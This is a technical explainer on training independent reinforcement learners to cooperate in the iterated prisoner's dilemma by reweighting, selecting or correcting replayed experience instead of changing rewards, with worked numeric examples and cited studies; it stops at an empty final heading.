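# Training multi-agent learners to cooperate by reshaping their experience, without changing the reward function

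## Why independent learners often defect, and where their experience can be changed

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents share an environment and learn by trial and error to collect more reward. When their interests partly conflict, each agent often learns to take what it can, and all of them end up with less than if they had cooperated. Some remedies change the rewards so that agents are also rewarded for helping others. Other remedies leave the rewards alone and change the experience the agents learn from. Before an update, the designer groups, weights, selects or extends the recorded rounds. These methods come from separate lines of research and have no established common name, but "experience reshaping" is a fair description.

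### The game and the value of patience

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Two letters give the joint action, meaning the choices of both players in one round, with the learner's own choice first. CD therefore means that the learner cooperates and the co-player, the other agent, defects. The payoffs, learner's first, are these:

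| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | CC: 3, 3 | CD: 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | DC: 5, 0 | DD: 1, 1 |

The usual payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the "temptation"), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the "reward"), P = 1 for mutual defection (the "punishment") and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector (the "sucker's payoff"). Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so in a single round a self-interested player defects whatever it expects the other to do. Two such players get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

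When a game is repeated, a player can base its choice on what happened in earlier rounds. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t rounds ahead multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. One can also read γ as the chance that another round follows. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. It won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for strategies submitted by game theorists (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*).

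How patient must a player be for cooperation with tit-for-tat to pay? Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last one, so elaborate plans gain nothing, and only three courses of play need comparing:

- Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ).
- Defecting forever brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ).
- Alternating, starting with a defection, brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − γ²).

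Permanent defection no longer beats steady cooperation once γ reaches (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2. Alternation still beats it until γ reaches (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. At γ = 0.6, between the two thresholds, cooperation is worth 7.5, permanent defection 6.5 and alternation 7.8. From 2/3 upward, steady cooperation is a best reply. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30, permanent defection 14 and alternation 26.3.

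Defection is also a best reply to permanent defection, however patient the player. The repeated game has many equilibria, and equilibrium analysis alone cannot tell us which of them a group of learners will reach (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*). The cooperative ones are "notoriously hard to converge to" through self-interested learning, according to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). Tit-for-tat is hard to sustain because a patient learner facing it does best by always cooperating, even after a defection, and so has no reason to keep up the threat of retaliation that protected it from exploitation. For pairs of learners that remember one round, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that mutual permanent defection is always stable and mutual tit-for-tat is always unstable.

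### Two ways to learn from a round

An independent learner learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. This is simpler than modeling joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players. The learner still needs some memory to play a strategy like tit-for-tat, so researchers usually give it at least the last joint action as its "state", the situation in which it chooses.

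Some learners estimate action values. An action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the learner expects from taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the learner nudges the estimate after each round toward what it has just observed. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the rule as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

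where r is the reward, s′ the next state, α a step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. Suppose the last joint action was CC, the learner values defection there at 18, and it defects while the co-player cooperates. It earns 5 and lands in state DC, where its best action has a value of, say, 16. With γ = 0.9 the target is 5 + 0.9 × 16 = 19.4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 18 to 18.14.

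Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. The policy has parameters θ, and after taking action a the learner applies

θ ← θ + α A ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and A is the advantage: the action's value minus the average value of the learner's behaviour in that state. Suppose that both players cooperate half the time, whatever came before. Counting immediate rewards only, defection is worth 3 on average and cooperation 1.5, so the learner's average is 2.25 and the advantages are +0.75 and −0.75. Let a single parameter θ, starting at 0, set the probability of cooperating through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With α = 0.1, one round of defection moves θ to −0.0375 and the probability of cooperating from 0.5 to about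 0.491. A round of cooperation, with its negative advantage, moves it by exactly as much in the same direction.

### Why both slide toward defection

The example generalises to any co-player that cooperates with a fixed probability p, regardless of the past. Defecting earns 1 + 4p on average and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting earns 1 + p more, which is positive for every p. Cooperating now does not raise later payoffs either, because the co-player will behave the same after either choice. Two learners that start out acting more or less at random face roughly this situation. Each learns to defect, and then neither gains by cooperating with the other.

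Wolfe and Plotkin make the condition exact for a simplified version of the game, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. They call a co-player's degree of reciprocity the amount by which it is likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. One more unit of cooperation then costs c and brings back b times that degree, so cooperating more pays only if the co-player's reciprocity exceeds c/b. Among strategies drawn uniformly at random the average reciprocity is zero. With c/b at one half, the gradient in such a population pointed toward less cooperation for every strategy. Reciprocity has to exist before it pays to cooperate, and a learner that ignores the other's learning, a naive learner, has no reason to create it. (Opponent shaping, in which an agent does take account of how its behaviour changes what the co-player will learn, attacks exactly this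 gap.)

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this by simulation in an appendix to their 2017 paper. Two agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, using the Adam optimiser to set the step sizes. Each agent saw only the last joint action, and every game began as if both had just cooperated, which favours cooperation. After each round the game stopped with probability 0.05, so games averaged 20 rounds. The policies available to the agents included tit-for-tat. By the arithmetic above, a 0.95 chance of another round makes cooperating with tit-for-tat worthwhile unless the temptation payoff is about 20 times the payoff for mutual cooperation. The researchers varied the temptation payoff and scaled the loss from being exploited along with it. They gave no success rate, but they reported that cooperation arose robustly only where it was the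 dominant choice, in which case the game is no longer a dilemma.

That is an old result about very small learners, but large ones show the same tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games of dividing goods. They labelled the actions A and B so that the models could not simply reproduce text about the dilemma from their training data. Although earlier training had inclined the models to cooperate, their average rewards settled at the level of greedy play in all three games.

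Independent learners do not always defect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives conditions under which simple Q-learners cooperate, and Wolfe and Plotkin got near-optimal cooperation from a large population of selfish learners that learned at different speeds.

### Records that go out of date

Many learners store past interactions in a replay buffer so they can reuse them. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual design: each record holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the learner draws batches of records to update its action values. Reuse lets the learner learn more from each round. It also makes neural network training steadier by keeping the network from fitting too closely to the latest events.

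When a single agent learns in a fixed environment, its records of past experience stay accurate. Even if its policy has since changed, the same action in the same state still leads to the same consequences. This no longer holds when a co-player is also learning, because the reward and next state also depend on the co-player's policy. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, since each agent changes it for the others as it learns.

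Old records can make cooperation look better or worse than it now is. If the co-player played tit-for-tat while the buffer filled but now always defects, the records support a value of 30 for steady cooperation at γ = 0.9. Steady cooperation now earns 0, while defection would earn 10. If the co-player instead always defected in the past and now plays tit-for-tat, the records show cooperation earning 0 every time. The learner therefore keeps defecting, for a total worth 10, when one unrewarded round of cooperation followed by mutual cooperation would be worth 27. The second error does more harm to cooperation because the learner may never try the move that would correct it.

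Foerster and colleagues observe that independent Q-learning often works well in practice without a replay buffer, because the learner can gradually track the others' changing policies. They add that replay undermines this by training the learner on obsolete experience. Before their paper, researchers had mostly kept the buffer short or switched it off, which meant agents had to play more to learn.

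### Where a change can enter

In the round discussed earlier, both players had cooperated in the previous round (CC), and then the learner defected while the co-player cooperated. The learner's experience of this round has four steps. The players act and receive their payoffs, the learner records the round, it later samples that record, and it uses the sample to make an update.

Reward shaping changes the reward the learner receives, so when the game pays 5 and 0, the designer can give the learner a different number. The bluntest version gives each player the sum of both payoffs, so that CC counts as 6, CD and DC as 5 and DD as 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the co-player does, and the dilemma disappears. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in Coins, a game on a small grid in which picking up any coin earns a point, but taking one of the other player's colour takes two points from that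 player. Over 100 training runs, agents learning from their own reward learned to grab every coin, while agents learning from the sum took only their own colour. The selfish agents averaged 2 points when paired with each other, and the cooperators averaged 68. But a selfish agent could exploit the cooperators, scoring 109 points while they scored −56. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) lists two milder versions: a bonus for influencing others and an aversion to unequal payoffs.

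Experience reshaping leaves the reward of 5 unchanged and acts on later steps. Once the record exists, the designer can group it with others, for instance by joint action or by the co-player who produced it. The designer can also extend it with rounds that nobody played, such as by supposing that DC continues for a while. At the sampling step, the designer can select which records the learner trains on. Prioritised replay, a common single-agent method, draws a record more often when the learner's prediction for it was badly off. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) adapts this idea to changing environments, also without altering the reward. At the update step, the designer can weight the records. If this record is given a weight of one fifth, the learner's estimate moves from 18 to 18.028 instead of 18.14.

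In action-value learning, changing the reward alters the target of 19.4, while weighting a single record alters only how fast the estimate approaches that target. When several records for the same state and action disagree, the weights and the selection of records also determine where the estimate settles. The distinction is less clear for policy gradients, because doubling a record's weight changes the policy exactly as doubling its advantage would.

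A change in the data alone can lead a learner to favour cooperation if it simply averages its immediate rewards for each action. If the co-player cooperated in half of the rounds where the learner cooperated and half of those where it defected, cooperation averages 1.5 and defection 3. If the co-player instead cooperated in 80% of the rounds where the learner cooperated and 20% of those where it defected, cooperation averages 2.4 and defection 1.8, with the same payoffs. A co-player that reciprocates will produce records like these. A designer can also produce them by choosing which rounds to keep, but the learner may then cooperate because of a pattern found only in its buffer, and receive 0 a round because the real co-player defects.

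## Sorting stored play by joint action: a worked example

The most direct way to make a buffer show reciprocity is to sort its rounds by joint action and count some of them more than others. Take the simplest possible learner, one with no memory, which keeps a single estimate for C and a single estimate for D. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Put every stored round into one of four groups: CC, CD, DC or DD.
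2. Give each group a weight.
3. Estimate the value of C as the weighted average payoff over CC and CD, and the value of D as the weighted average payoff over DC and DD.
4. Move the policy a little toward the action with the higher estimate, play more rounds, and start again.

Every round in a group gave the learner the same reward (3 in CC, 0 in CD, 5 in DC, 1 in DD), so the weights cannot change any reward. They change only how often the co-player seems to have cooperated, both when the learner cooperated and when the learner defected.

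### Learning through Probing

One published method sorts stored play in this way. *Learning through Probing* (2018) describes it in full, and Anastassacos and Musolesi (2019) present it briefly in *Towards Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Architectures for Social Dilemmas*. The method does not weight the groups, so the weighting worked out below is an illustration, not a published algorithm.

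In Learning through Probing, each agent has a "player", which learns the final policy, and a "probe", which tries things out in its place. The probes of both agents first play each other and fill a buffer, which the algorithm splits by joint action. For each group, the algorithm updates both probes on that group alone, then has them play five more rounds, updating them again after each one. The probes actually play these rounds, whereas in other methods the repetition of a joint action is only hypothetical. The algorithm then adds up the rewards from these rounds as r₁ + ηr₂ + η²r₃ + η³r₄ + η⁴r₅ and trains the player on the total. The parameter η sets how much the later rounds count, and at η = 0 the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

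The exercise is meant to let the learner find out how its defection affects the co-player. A probe that has just trained on rounds in which the other side exploited it will tend to defect, which lowers the exploiter's later rewards. Suppose a stretch of play opens with DC, followed by four rounds of DD. Its total reward is 5 + η + η² + η³ + η⁴. Five rounds of CC bring 3(1 + η + η² + η³ + η⁴), which is larger when η exceeds about 0.52.

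In the experiments, the shift from defection to cooperation came at a somewhat higher η, around 0.7. Pairs with a lower η learned to defect, much like pairs of plain Q-learners, which ended in defection every time over 10,000 iterations. Pairs with a higher η learned to cooperate and earned the maximum payoff from mutual cooperation. The threshold is approximate because the researchers list results for only four values of η (0.01, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.99).

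The method also did reasonably well against fixed strategies. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, it scored 300, the same as Q-learning. The results table shows it slightly behind Q-learning against two of the five fixed strategies, although the paper describes it as doing at least as well against all of them. It scored 154.5 to Q-learning's 166.7 against a strategy that tests whether its opponent retaliates, and 384.9 to Q-learning's 391.6 against one that defects after three cooperative moves in a row.

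Two features of the method limit what we can conclude from it about sorting itself. The player trains on a sum of later rewards instead of the single round's payoff, so the training signal changes even though the game does not. Also, when both agents learn, the method simulates both of them learning, so it relies on the co-player's probe adapting much as the real co-player would.

### Weighting the groups

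One way to use weights alone, with no probes and no further play, is to count each group equally. C then averages 3 and 0, for a value of 1.5, and D averages 5 and 1, for a value of 3, so defection wins easily. These are the values one would get against a co-player who chooses between C and D by flipping a coin, whatever the real co-player does.

Now count individual rounds instead, but count each round in the matching groups, CC and DD, w times. Let p be the share of rounds in which the co-player cooperates, and suppose that it does so independently of the learner's choice. Then

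estimate of C = 3wp / (wp + 1 − p)

estimate of D = (5p + w(1 − p)) / (p + w(1 − p))

When p is one half, these become 3w/(w + 1) and (5 + w)/(w + 1), so C has the higher value when w exceeds 2.5. For general payoffs, this threshold is (T − S)/(R − P).

With w = 3, the estimates and the true averages compare like this:

| Co-player cooperates | Estimate of C | Estimate of D | True average of C | True average of D |
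|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of rounds | 0.75 | 1.14 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.69 | 1.50 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.63 | 2.75 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 4.00 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives 22p² − 19p + 3 = 0, with solutions at about 0.21 and 0.66. C looks better only when p is between them. Two identical learners that both start with a cooperation rate below 0.21 therefore end up in mutual defection. If they start above 0.21, even above 0.66, they move to a rate of about 0.66 and stay there. Each then earns about 2.54 a round, compared with 1 under mutual defection, but either could earn 3.62 by always defecting while the other kept cooperating at the same rate.

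Full cooperation is out of reach because, when the co-player nearly always cooperates, there are too few DD rounds for tripling their weight to have much effect. The estimate of D then approaches 5 and that of C approaches 3. Raising w to 10 widens the range to between roughly 0.05 and 0.91, but no finite weight extends it to 1.

One could avoid this by giving each group a fixed total weight, however few rounds it contains. With a weight of 3 on CC and DD, the estimates would stay at 2.25 for cooperating and 2.00 for defecting as long as no group is empty, and the learner would move toward full cooperation. But it would do so with any co-player, even one who cooperates only once in a hundred rounds, against whom cooperating is worth 0.03 a round and defecting 1.04.

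The result also depends on which of the matching groups gets the extra weight. When both players cooperate half the time, counting only CC more can never make the learner prefer C, because the estimate of C stays below 3 while the estimate of D is exactly 3. Counting only DD more does work once its weight exceeds 7, so this learner is moved mostly by the evidence that defection goes badly.

### The weights must link the two players' actions

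These results are instances of a general one. Suppose the learner takes action a with probability x(a) and the co-player independently takes action b with probability y(b). Suppose also that the weight on each joint action factors into a part for the learner's action and a part for the co-player's, u(a) × v(b), with all the factors positive. The weighted average payoff for action a is then

Σ x(a) y(b) u(a) v(b) r(a, b) / Σ x(a) y(b) u(a) v(b)

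where both sums run over the co-player's actions b. The terms x(a) and u(a) appear in every part of both sums, so they cancel. What remains is an ordinary average of the payoffs r(a, b), in which the co-player cooperates with some probability q that depends on y and v. This q is the same for both of the learner's actions. Defection therefore comes out ahead by

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

which is the familiar 1 + q with the payoffs used here, and positive for any prisoner's dilemma.

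So no weights of this kind can produce cooperation in the game without memory, however extreme they are. For example, it does not help to count the learner's cooperative rounds ten times, or the co-player's, or to do both. Importance weights that correct for a change in the co-player's policy also factor in this way here, so they cannot produce cooperation on their own.

A simple test for four positive weights is to divide the product of the weights on CC and DD by the product of the weights on CD and DC. If the result is 1, the weights factor and defection wins. With w = 3 on the matching groups, the result is 9, so after sorting, the odds of the co-player cooperating look nine times as high when the learner cooperates as when it defects. Cooperation needs a result above 1 to win, but that may not be enough. If the co-player seems to cooperate with probability q(C) when the learner cooperates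 and q(D) when it defects, C wins only if 3q(C) is greater than 1 + 4q(D), which is impossible once q(D) reaches one half. This resembles Wolfe and Plotkin's condition that reciprocity must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, but here the reciprocity is within the same round and the designer supplies it.

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, prove a more general result about biased replay in Q-learning. If the probability of replaying each record settles and the learner keeps trying every action, its action values converge to the correct values for a different environment, whose rewards and transitions follow the replayed data. They used this to make a learner cautious. In one small grid, some moves gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, so their average reward was positive. Half of the updates came from replay, which favoured actions with highly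 variable rewards and, within those, the worst outcomes. The learner took a longer route around these moves, while ordinary Q-learning went straight through them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem's "different environment" has the original payoff for each joint action, as long as the record includes the joint action. The difference is that the co-player seems to match the learner's move more often than it really does. The theorem assumes a fixed environment, so it covers a co-player with a fixed policy but not one that is learning at the same time.

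Szlak and Shamir's algorithm also mixes replay with fresh rounds, which weakens the effect of the weighting. If half of the updates for each action came from unweighted play against a coin-flipping opponent, the values at w = 3 would be 1.875 for C and 2.5 for D, so the learner would still defect.

### When the co-player does not match

The weighted learner acts as if its co-player tends to choose the same action as the learner in each round. How bad is it if this assumption is false?

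Sorting play by joint action does no harm against a co-player who always plays the same action. If the co-player always cooperates, the CD and DD groups are empty, and the learner compares a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 5 for defecting. If the co-player always defects, it compares 0 with 1. The weights cancel in both cases, so the learner defects, as it should if it cares only about its own payoff.

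The weighting misleads the learner when its co-player chooses by flipping a coin. With w = 3, the learner estimates 2.25 for C and 2.00 for D, while the true values are 1.5 and 3, so it ends up cooperating and earns half of what it could. The same error arises with any co-player whose cooperation rate is fixed between 0.21 and 0.66. The weighted estimates would not reveal the error, so to detect it the learner would have to compare the payoff it expected from cooperating with the payoff it received.

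Tit-for-tat does reciprocate, but one round late. If a learner without memory chooses at random, tit-for-tat's move depends on the learner's previous choice and is unrelated to the current one. Records sorted by the joint action of a single round therefore contain no sign of reciprocity. When the learner starts out cooperating half the time, the weights happen to push in the right direction, but its cooperation rate stops at 0.66, although a patient player does best by always cooperating with tit-for-tat. Giving the learner memory of the last round fixes this by letting it detect the link between its previous choice and tit-for-tat's current move.

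A learner can also try to work out from its records how the co-player responds, instead of assuming it. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the co-player's action from the situation and a possible action of the learner. The training data are short sequences of consecutive rounds sampled from stored play, so that the model can recognise patterns such as retaliation.

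The prediction does not by itself make the learner cooperate. The method also adds a second term to each action value, which estimates what the co-player gets by swapping the roles in the learner's own value function. With single-round payoffs, equal weight on both terms, and a co-player that flips a coin, cooperating is worth 1.5 to the learner and 4 to the co-player, for a total of 5.5. Defecting is worth 3 and 0.5, for a total of 3.5. The learner therefore prefers to cooperate, even though the model correctly predicts that the co-player will not reciprocate. This is close to rewarding the learner for the sum of both payoffs, except that the learner never observes the co-player's reward.

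Morri and colleagues guard against exploitation separately, by having the agent learn a second, hostile policy that subtracts the co-player's estimated value. The agent switches between the two policies depending on how the co-player behaves. In their tests, one such agent could get standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

### Is this reward shaping in disguise?

For a policy gradient that multiplies each update by the reward, weighting the stored play is equivalent to changing the rewards, because the weight multiplies the update too. With w = 3, the learner trains as if the payoffs were 9 for CC, 0 for CD, 5 for DC and 3 for DD.

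The game is now a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two stable outcomes. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction p of the rounds, cooperating is the better choice when 9p > 5p + 3(1 − p), or p > 3/7.

It gets worse, because the result depends on where one puts the zero of the payoff scale. Policy-gradient learners often subtract a "baseline" from every reward before the update. In the original game, subtracting the same number from all four payoffs makes no difference to anyone's incentives. Once the weights are in place it changes the game:

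| Subtracted from every payoff | CC | CD | DC | DD | Cooperation gains ground when the co-player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 3 | in more than 3/7 of rounds |
| 1.75 | 3.75 | −1.75 | 3.25 | −2.25 | at any rate |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 2 | −6 | in fewer than 3/5 of rounds |

If nothing is subtracted, cooperation spreads only when it is already fairly common. Subtracting 3 makes it spread only when it is not too common, and subtracting 1.75 makes cooperating always better, which removes the dilemma. The method is hard to defend because its outcome depends on this arbitrary choice.

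A constant baseline normally pushes C and D equally hard, so its effects cancel on average. Here the learner's cooperative rounds carry an average weight of 1 + 2p and its defecting rounds 3 − 2p. These weights are equal only when p is one half, so the choice of baseline is harmless only in that case. Researchers who train language models have run into a similar problem with data collected under an older policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that a baseline leaves the standard update unbiased, but that this fails for such data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that shifting the baseline by a constant keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data.

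The most common baseline is the learner's own average payoff, which turns the reward into an advantage. For two learners with the same cooperation rate, the weighted update then raises cooperation when that rate is between about 0.14 and 0.66. This is close to the range for weighted averages, so a sensible baseline removes most of the oddity, though the calculation still has to be redone for each new baseline.

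Weighted averages do not have this defect. Each estimate is a weighted sum divided by the total weight for its action, so subtracting 3 from every payoff lowers both estimates by 3 and does not change which is higher. Changing the rewards could produce the same estimates, but the rewards needed depend on how often the co-player cooperates. If it cooperates half the time, the payoffs would have to be 4.5 for CC, 0 for CD, 2.5 for DC and 1.5 for DD. If it cooperates 90% of the time, they would have to be about 3.2 for CC and 4.2 for DC. A designer who shaped rewards this way would have to keep adjusting them as the co-player learned.

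Part of the objection still holds, because a designer who reweights records changes what the learner optimises, even if the rewards in the buffer are the original ones. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) proves that sampling records unevenly has the same expected effect as sampling them evenly while minimising a different error measure. In some standard tests, replacing prioritised replay with such a measure did not reduce performance.

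But changing a learner's objective is not always equivalent to changing its payoffs, and the difference can affect behaviour. Facing a co-player who always cooperates, the policy-gradient learner without a baseline compares 9 with 5 and cooperates, while the averaging learner compares 3 with 5 and defects. The policy-gradient learner in effect acts as if mutual cooperation paid more than it does. The averaging learner still maximises its own payoff, but from a wrong estimate of which action earns more, and playing with the right co-player can correct that estimate.

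### Choosing partners

The belief can be true. If cooperators can stay with other cooperators and leave defectors, a learner that cooperates will meet more cooperation. Its experience changes because its partners change, and the records of that experience are accurate.

*Learning through Probing* reports a simple example with two Q-learners in a small population, where each match paired an agent with a random opponent for 20 rounds. When the two Q-learners had only each other to play, they learned to defect. Adding two tit-for-tat players led both to learn to cooperate consistently, with the same rewards and learning rule. Adding a strategy that punishes defection for longer did not have this effect.

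In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) then let the agents choose their partners. Agents that maximised a purely selfish objective learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with the others.

Under "Out-for-Tat", a common rule for choosing partners, two players stay together if both cooperated and otherwise draw new partners. Suppose a quarter of a population always cooperates and the rest always defect. A defector meets a new partner every round and earns an average of 2 per round. A cooperator averages 0.75 in the first round, but it keeps the first cooperative partner it finds. Its average rises to 2.05 in the fourth round, its total passes the defector's by the ninth, and in the long run it approaches 3 per round.

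In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) work out how such rules affect a whole population of policy-gradient learners. Each agent cooperates with a probability that stays fixed between updates. Cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by c and raises its partner's by b. An agent plays a short series of rounds, changing partners according to the rule, and then updates its policy on the total reward.

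In a series of two rounds under Out-for-Tat, an agent that defects in the first round gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability m, the population's average cooperation rate. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and otherwise gets a new one. A partner who cooperated is more likely than average to cooperate again, so the agent's chance of meeting cooperation in the second round is s + m(1 − m), where s is the average of the squared cooperation rates. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises this chance by s − m², the variance of the cooperation rates in the population.

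Cooperating in the first round therefore adds b times the variance to the second-round reward. Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, so the learning update favours it only if b times the variance exceeds 2c. If everyone has the same cooperation rate, choosing partners gains nothing and cooperation declines. Since the variance of a probability is at most 1/4, b must be more than 8 times c. Russell and colleagues state a weaker requirement of 4 times. Longer series lower the required ratio because a good partnership then brings benefits over more rounds.

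The reverse rule, under which two players stay together only if both defected, works exactly as well over two rounds. It works by keeping defectors together, not by rewarding cooperation. Always staying and always switching both lead to universal defection. Always staying fails, even though long partnerships are supposed to help, because these agents do not remember what their partner did and so cannot reciprocate.

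Even with enough variance, the analysis predicts that every agent's cooperation rate rises on average but stops rising before the population reaches full cooperation. Russell and colleagues then added the randomness of individual updates and ran 30 simulations with 1,000 agents each, setting b to 3 and c to 0.1. Under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors.

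Those runs started with cooperation rates drawn from a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at one half and has a variance of 0.05. That makes b times the variance 0.15, a little below the 0.2 needed. Random differences between the agents' updates presumably supplied the remaining variance. Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. When all agents started at exactly one half, a cluster of cooperators formed only at higher learning rates, which make the updates noisier and spread the population out faster.

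In this analysis the partner rule is part of the environment and a designer would have to enforce it, but agents may be able to learn such a rule themselves. In *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), agents simultaneously learned how to play and when to leave, and they discovered both tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat on their own.

### Cooperating with similar agents

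Partner selection takes at least two rounds to work. The players' actions can also be connected within a single round, as the weights on CC and DD assume, if each agent can tell how similar the other is to itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that act after receiving one number, a noisy measure of how much their policies differ.

In the main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate.

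Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more. The gap is now 0.1. This player cooperates only if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 20% of the time, which raises its payoff by 0.2. But the other player now cooperates only if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, so it defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first player's payoff by 0.3. Overall, the first player's payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Raising the threshold does not help either, because it makes the other player defect more and does not change the first player's own behaviour. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the single-round game.

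The dependence is real here because the co-player responds to the policy itself. With a suitable measure of similarity, agents can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The measure must be credible, and the approach would still fail against a co-player that ignores it and acts at random.

Learning to cooperate in this way is harder than showing that such cooperation is stable. When the researchers started two neural networks at random and let each in turn learn a best response to the other, the networks generally ended up defecting. The researchers got partial cooperation by first training each policy to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against randomly generated policies. The agents needed some experience with a co-player that matched them before ordinary self-interested learning would keep them cooperating.

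## Correcting old records when the co-player has changed

When a co-player changes its policy, the rounds stored before the change no longer reflect how it plays. Importance sampling is a standard statistical correction for this mismatch. It estimates an average under the new distribution from samples drawn under the old one by multiplying each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old probability. The estimate is right on average but often very noisy, as *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration* (2020) notes.

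Foerster and colleagues adapted this to multi-agent replay. They reasoned that, for an independent learner, data from an earlier stage of training amount to data from a slightly different environment. The rules of the game have stayed the same, and only the co-players' choices have shifted. The importance weight for a record therefore needs only those choices:

weight = π_now(b | s) / π_then(b | s)

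Here b is the co-player's recorded action in state s, π_then is the co-player's policy when the round took place, and π_now is its current policy. The learner stores the denominator with the record and computes the numerator when it draws the record from the buffer. It then multiplies the record's squared prediction error by the weight. With several co-players, the weight is the product of their ratios. The formula omits the learner's own action because Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each of the learner's actions, regardless of how often it chose them in the past.

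### From 80% cooperation to 20%

Suppose that the co-player cooperated in 80% of rounds while the buffer filled and cooperates in 20% now. Each of its recorded cooperations gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each recorded defection gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the learner itself chose C and D equally often, 1,000 stored rounds look like this:

| Joint action | Stored rounds | Weight | Rounds after weighting |
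|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |
| CD | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| DC | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |
| DD | 100 | 4 | 400 |

Without the weights, C averages 2.4 and D averages 4.2. With them, C averages (100 × 3 + 400 × 0)/500 = 0.6 and D averages (100 × 5 + 400 × 1)/500 = 1.8. These are the expected payoffs against a co-player who cooperates 20% of the time.

Defection still yields more reward than cooperation, by 1.2 a round instead of 1.8. The method uses only the co-player's actions, not the joint action, so it cannot produce cooperation by itself in a game without memory, as shown earlier. The correction makes the buffer accurate for the current co-player, and if that co-player mostly defects, the corrected data also favour defection.

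Accurate data can also favour cooperation if the co-player has started to reciprocate. Suppose the learner remembers the last joint action, and the co-player flipped a coin while the buffer filled but now plays tit-for-tat. After rounds in which the learner cooperated, the co-player's recorded cooperations get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and its defections a weight of 0. After rounds in which the learner defected, the weights are swapped. The reweighted records match play against tit-for-tat. At γ = 0.9, continued mutual cooperation is now worth 30, while defecting once and then cooperating again is worth 29.3, so the learner cooperates. The uncorrected records would have favoured defection by 1.5 a round.

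This works only if the old co-player sometimes did what the new one does. In the earlier example, the co-player always defected and then switched to tit-for-tat. The buffer contains only defections after the learner's cooperative moves, and tit-for-tat would never defect there, so all those records get a weight of 0. This removes the misleading evidence, but the learner has nothing to replace it with until it plays new rounds. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related point about single agents, where the correction depends on how similar the old and new policies are and how well the buffer covers the situations the new policy encounters.

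### Why the weights are noisy

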